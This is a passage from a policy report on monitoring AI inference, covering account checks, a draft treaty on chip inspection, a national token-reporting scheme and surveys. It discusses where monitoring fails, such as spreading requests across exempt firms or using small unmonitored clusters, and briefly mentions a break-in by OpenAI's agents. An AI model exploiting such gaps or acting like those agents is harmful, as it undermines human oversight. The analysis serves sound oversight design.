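Extending customer checks to hosted models would help investigators link accounts, but checking everyone would be expensive. If a platform with a million accounts spent 15 minutes on each, the checks would take 250,000 hours, or a year's work for about 140 people. Relative to its size, a small host would find the checks harder to afford than a large one, because it would have to build the same procedures for far fewer customers.

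Checking the 1% of accounts that spend the most would take only 2,500 hours, but it would probably miss lightly used accounts like the ones Moonshot forwarded its customers' requests through. A link between accounts, such as a shared payment card, would be a better trigger for a check. The platform would then check few people and have a reason for each check.

### Monitoring inference by treaty

The most ambitious proposal for monitoring chips comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that considers superhuman AI an extinction risk. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) sets out a draft treaty led by the United States and China. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require governments to place every cluster larger than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or their equivalent,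 in a declared facility. Governments would update their registers of these clusters at least every 90 days.

Inspectors would mainly check that the chips run existing models and do not train new ones. They could measure power, heat and network traffic, install cameras, or rerun a sample of the work the operator declared. They could also limit the speed of the connections between chips, because training needs much faster connections than inference does.

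It is much harder to verify that a running model is not doing something dangerous. Scher and colleagues write that it is "unclear how difficult it would be to monitor AI inference activities". They note that companies already look for users who want help with biological weapons, but nobody knows how complete this monitoring is or whether it would still work on more capable models. They expect monitoring to become harder and more expensive as models improve, and perhaps impossible.

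In their view, the problem was manageable in August 2025 because existing models did not obviously seem able to advance superintelligence research much on their own. That argument is weaker now that laboratories use their models to help build the next ones. If inference can speed up forbidden research, a treaty that separates training from inference fails to cover an important way to violate it.

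Token records could support the power audits described earlier, but inspectors couldn't use them to tell forbidden AI research from ordinary programming. Inspectors would need to see at least samples of the content, which would conflict with trade secrets, users' privacy and military secrecy. Scher and colleagues accept that intelligence agencies and armed forces may resist any monitoring of their data centres.

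### A reporting scheme

A national government could start with a much less intrusive scheme, such as the one below. This scheme has separate reports for statistics, internal use and misuse, because each needs to reach different readers at a different speed.

| Report | Main fields | Who files it | When | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usage totals | New input, cached input, reasoning and visible output; requests; active accounts; spending; all by country and model, with free use separate | Model providers, clouds that sell model access, routers | Monthly, within 10 days | The public, after a statistics office has merged small groups |
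| Weekly indicators | The same totals, plus the share of agents, of the ten largest customers and of known resellers | The same companies | Weekly, within 3 days | The statistics office |
| Internal use | Tokens and chip hours for unreleased models, by purpose; number of actions without human approval | Developers of frontier models | Weekly, within 3 days | A small technical safety agency |
| Campaign reports | Number of accounts, dates, methods, shared indicators, type of evidence | Any company that finds an organised campaign | Within 72 hours | The safety agency and affected companies |

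Each report would also list events that can distort the figures, such as a new tokeniser, a price change or a free trial. Routers would report how many tokens they sent to each provider so that the statistics office could avoid counting them twice.

When a weekly figure sets off an alarm, the office would first ask the company whether one of these events or a single customer explains it. If not, it would check whether other companies show the same change. If the change remains unexplained, a rise in agents could lead a labour ministry to survey the affected industries, while a rise in internal use would go to the safety agency, which could ask for logs or send someone to inspect. The decision to suspend an account would stay with the provider, which would review the account first rather than act on a total.

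The number of false alarms seems manageable. If 30 companies each reported five series, and the office applied the simple four-period alarm rule from earlier, which has a false-alarm rate of about 3.7%, it would get between five and six false alarms a week, or about 290 a year. If each took a day to resolve, one or two people could do the work. Real series are less regular than this calculation assumes, so the office might need several more people.

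How would the scheme have performed on events already described?

- **The rise of agents in autumn 2025.** The office could have seen whether the small increase on OpenRouter in October also occurred at the large providers. For the false alarm in May, the share of the ten largest customers might have shown that only a few companies were responsible.
- **Ox Alpha.** The split between free and paid use would have explained most of the week's jump immediately.
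- **The distillation campaigns.** The totals would have shown nothing, but a campaign report could have warned other providers within days of the discovery. A company could still delay its report by being slow to conclude that it had found a campaign, so the deadline should start at the first ban of linked accounts.
- **The break-in by OpenAI's agents.** Internal totals would probably not have revealed it. The campaign report would have to cover a developer's own agents as well as its customers, and somebody at the company would still have to notice the incident.
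- **Misuse on private hardware.** The scheme would miss it completely.

Companies will object that the totals expose trade secrets, and in a concentrated market that objection has merit. Suppose one provider handles 60% of a country's tokens, another handles 35% and several small ones share the rest. The provider with 35% can subtract its own figure from the published total and learn that its main rival has at most 65%. The office could round the national figure or publish it a few months late, while still using the exact data for alarms. Monthly public figures may also move share prices, so all companies' figures should come out at the same time.

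Campaign reports pose the greatest danger of state surveillance because they contain payment links and network addresses, and a government could call a group of activists a "campaign". The law should therefore define a short list of qualifying offences, leave customers' names and prompts with the provider, and require a court order to obtain either. The statistics office should have no access to campaign reports. These limits may fail under a government that ignores its courts, which is a good reason not to build a central database of accounts.

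Small companies could report only their total tokens, once a year. The office would then ask for full reports only from the largest companies that together handle 95% of the traffic. This would spare start-ups weekly paperwork, but people running a misuse campaign could spread their requests over dozens of exempt companies. Companies of every size should therefore have to report campaigns they find. A company that finds none in a given year would have no campaign report to file.

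Some users will move to models that nobody monitors. Collecting statistics should cause little of this by itself, because the statistics do not identify anyone. Identity checks give both criminals and a lawyer with a sensitive case a stronger reason to leave, so a government that wants complete statistics should avoid tying them to identity checks. If hosted use fell while chip sales and surveys showed growth, that would suggest traffic had moved to unmonitored models.

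### Chips, tool registries and surveys

Computing capacity is harder to fake than token counts. Scher and colleagues argue that data centres with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents are hard to hide because of their size and power use, and that intelligence agencies could probably find ones with around 10,000. Detection may become quite difficult below 100 chips. A register of chips would therefore give a good upper limit on how much inference a country can run.

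It would do little against small-scale misuse. By the earlier approximation, a chip delivering 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second can process 20,000 tokens a second with a model that has 10 billion active parameters. Sixteen such chips, the most that the draft treaty leaves unmonitored, could process a million tokens in about three seconds. Even if they wrote text at a tenth of that speed, they would need only half a minute to produce as much as the fake-news operation in Bangladesh did.

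Tool registries are public and cost almost nothing to monitor. Stein tested the method on payment tools in a trial with the UK's financial authorities, who care more about what agents can do with money than about how many tokens they use. Network addresses also show roughly where tools are used. Stein estimated that about half of tool use was in the United States, a fifth in Western Europe and 5% in China, though the data came from a registry that mainly serves Western developers.

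Download counts have weaknesses, and the number of published tools is becoming less informative. The share of new tool servers that developers built with AI assistance rose from 6% in January 2025 to 62% in February 2026. When an agent can write a tool in minutes, a thousand new tools may reflect much less human interest than before. A regulator could still use registries to decide which kinds of tool to ask banks about.

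Surveys are slower but cover use that routers can't see, including direct contracts and models on a firm's own machines. The Census Bureau's panels contain about 200,000 firms each, and one panel answers every two weeks. If a fifth of a panel responded and 20% of those firms used AI, the standard error would be

√(0.2 × 0.8 ÷ 40,000) = 0.002,

or 0.2 percentage points, before any correction for which firms choose to answer. That is precise enough to detect a national rise of one point. Two extra questions, on how much the firm spent on AI last month and whether any of its AI systems work without a person present, would address the survey's main weakness.

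A labour ministry that wants to track AI adoption and can afford only one data source should choose a survey, though surveys don't help against misuse. If it can also get weekly token totals, it can use them to decide which industries to survey next.
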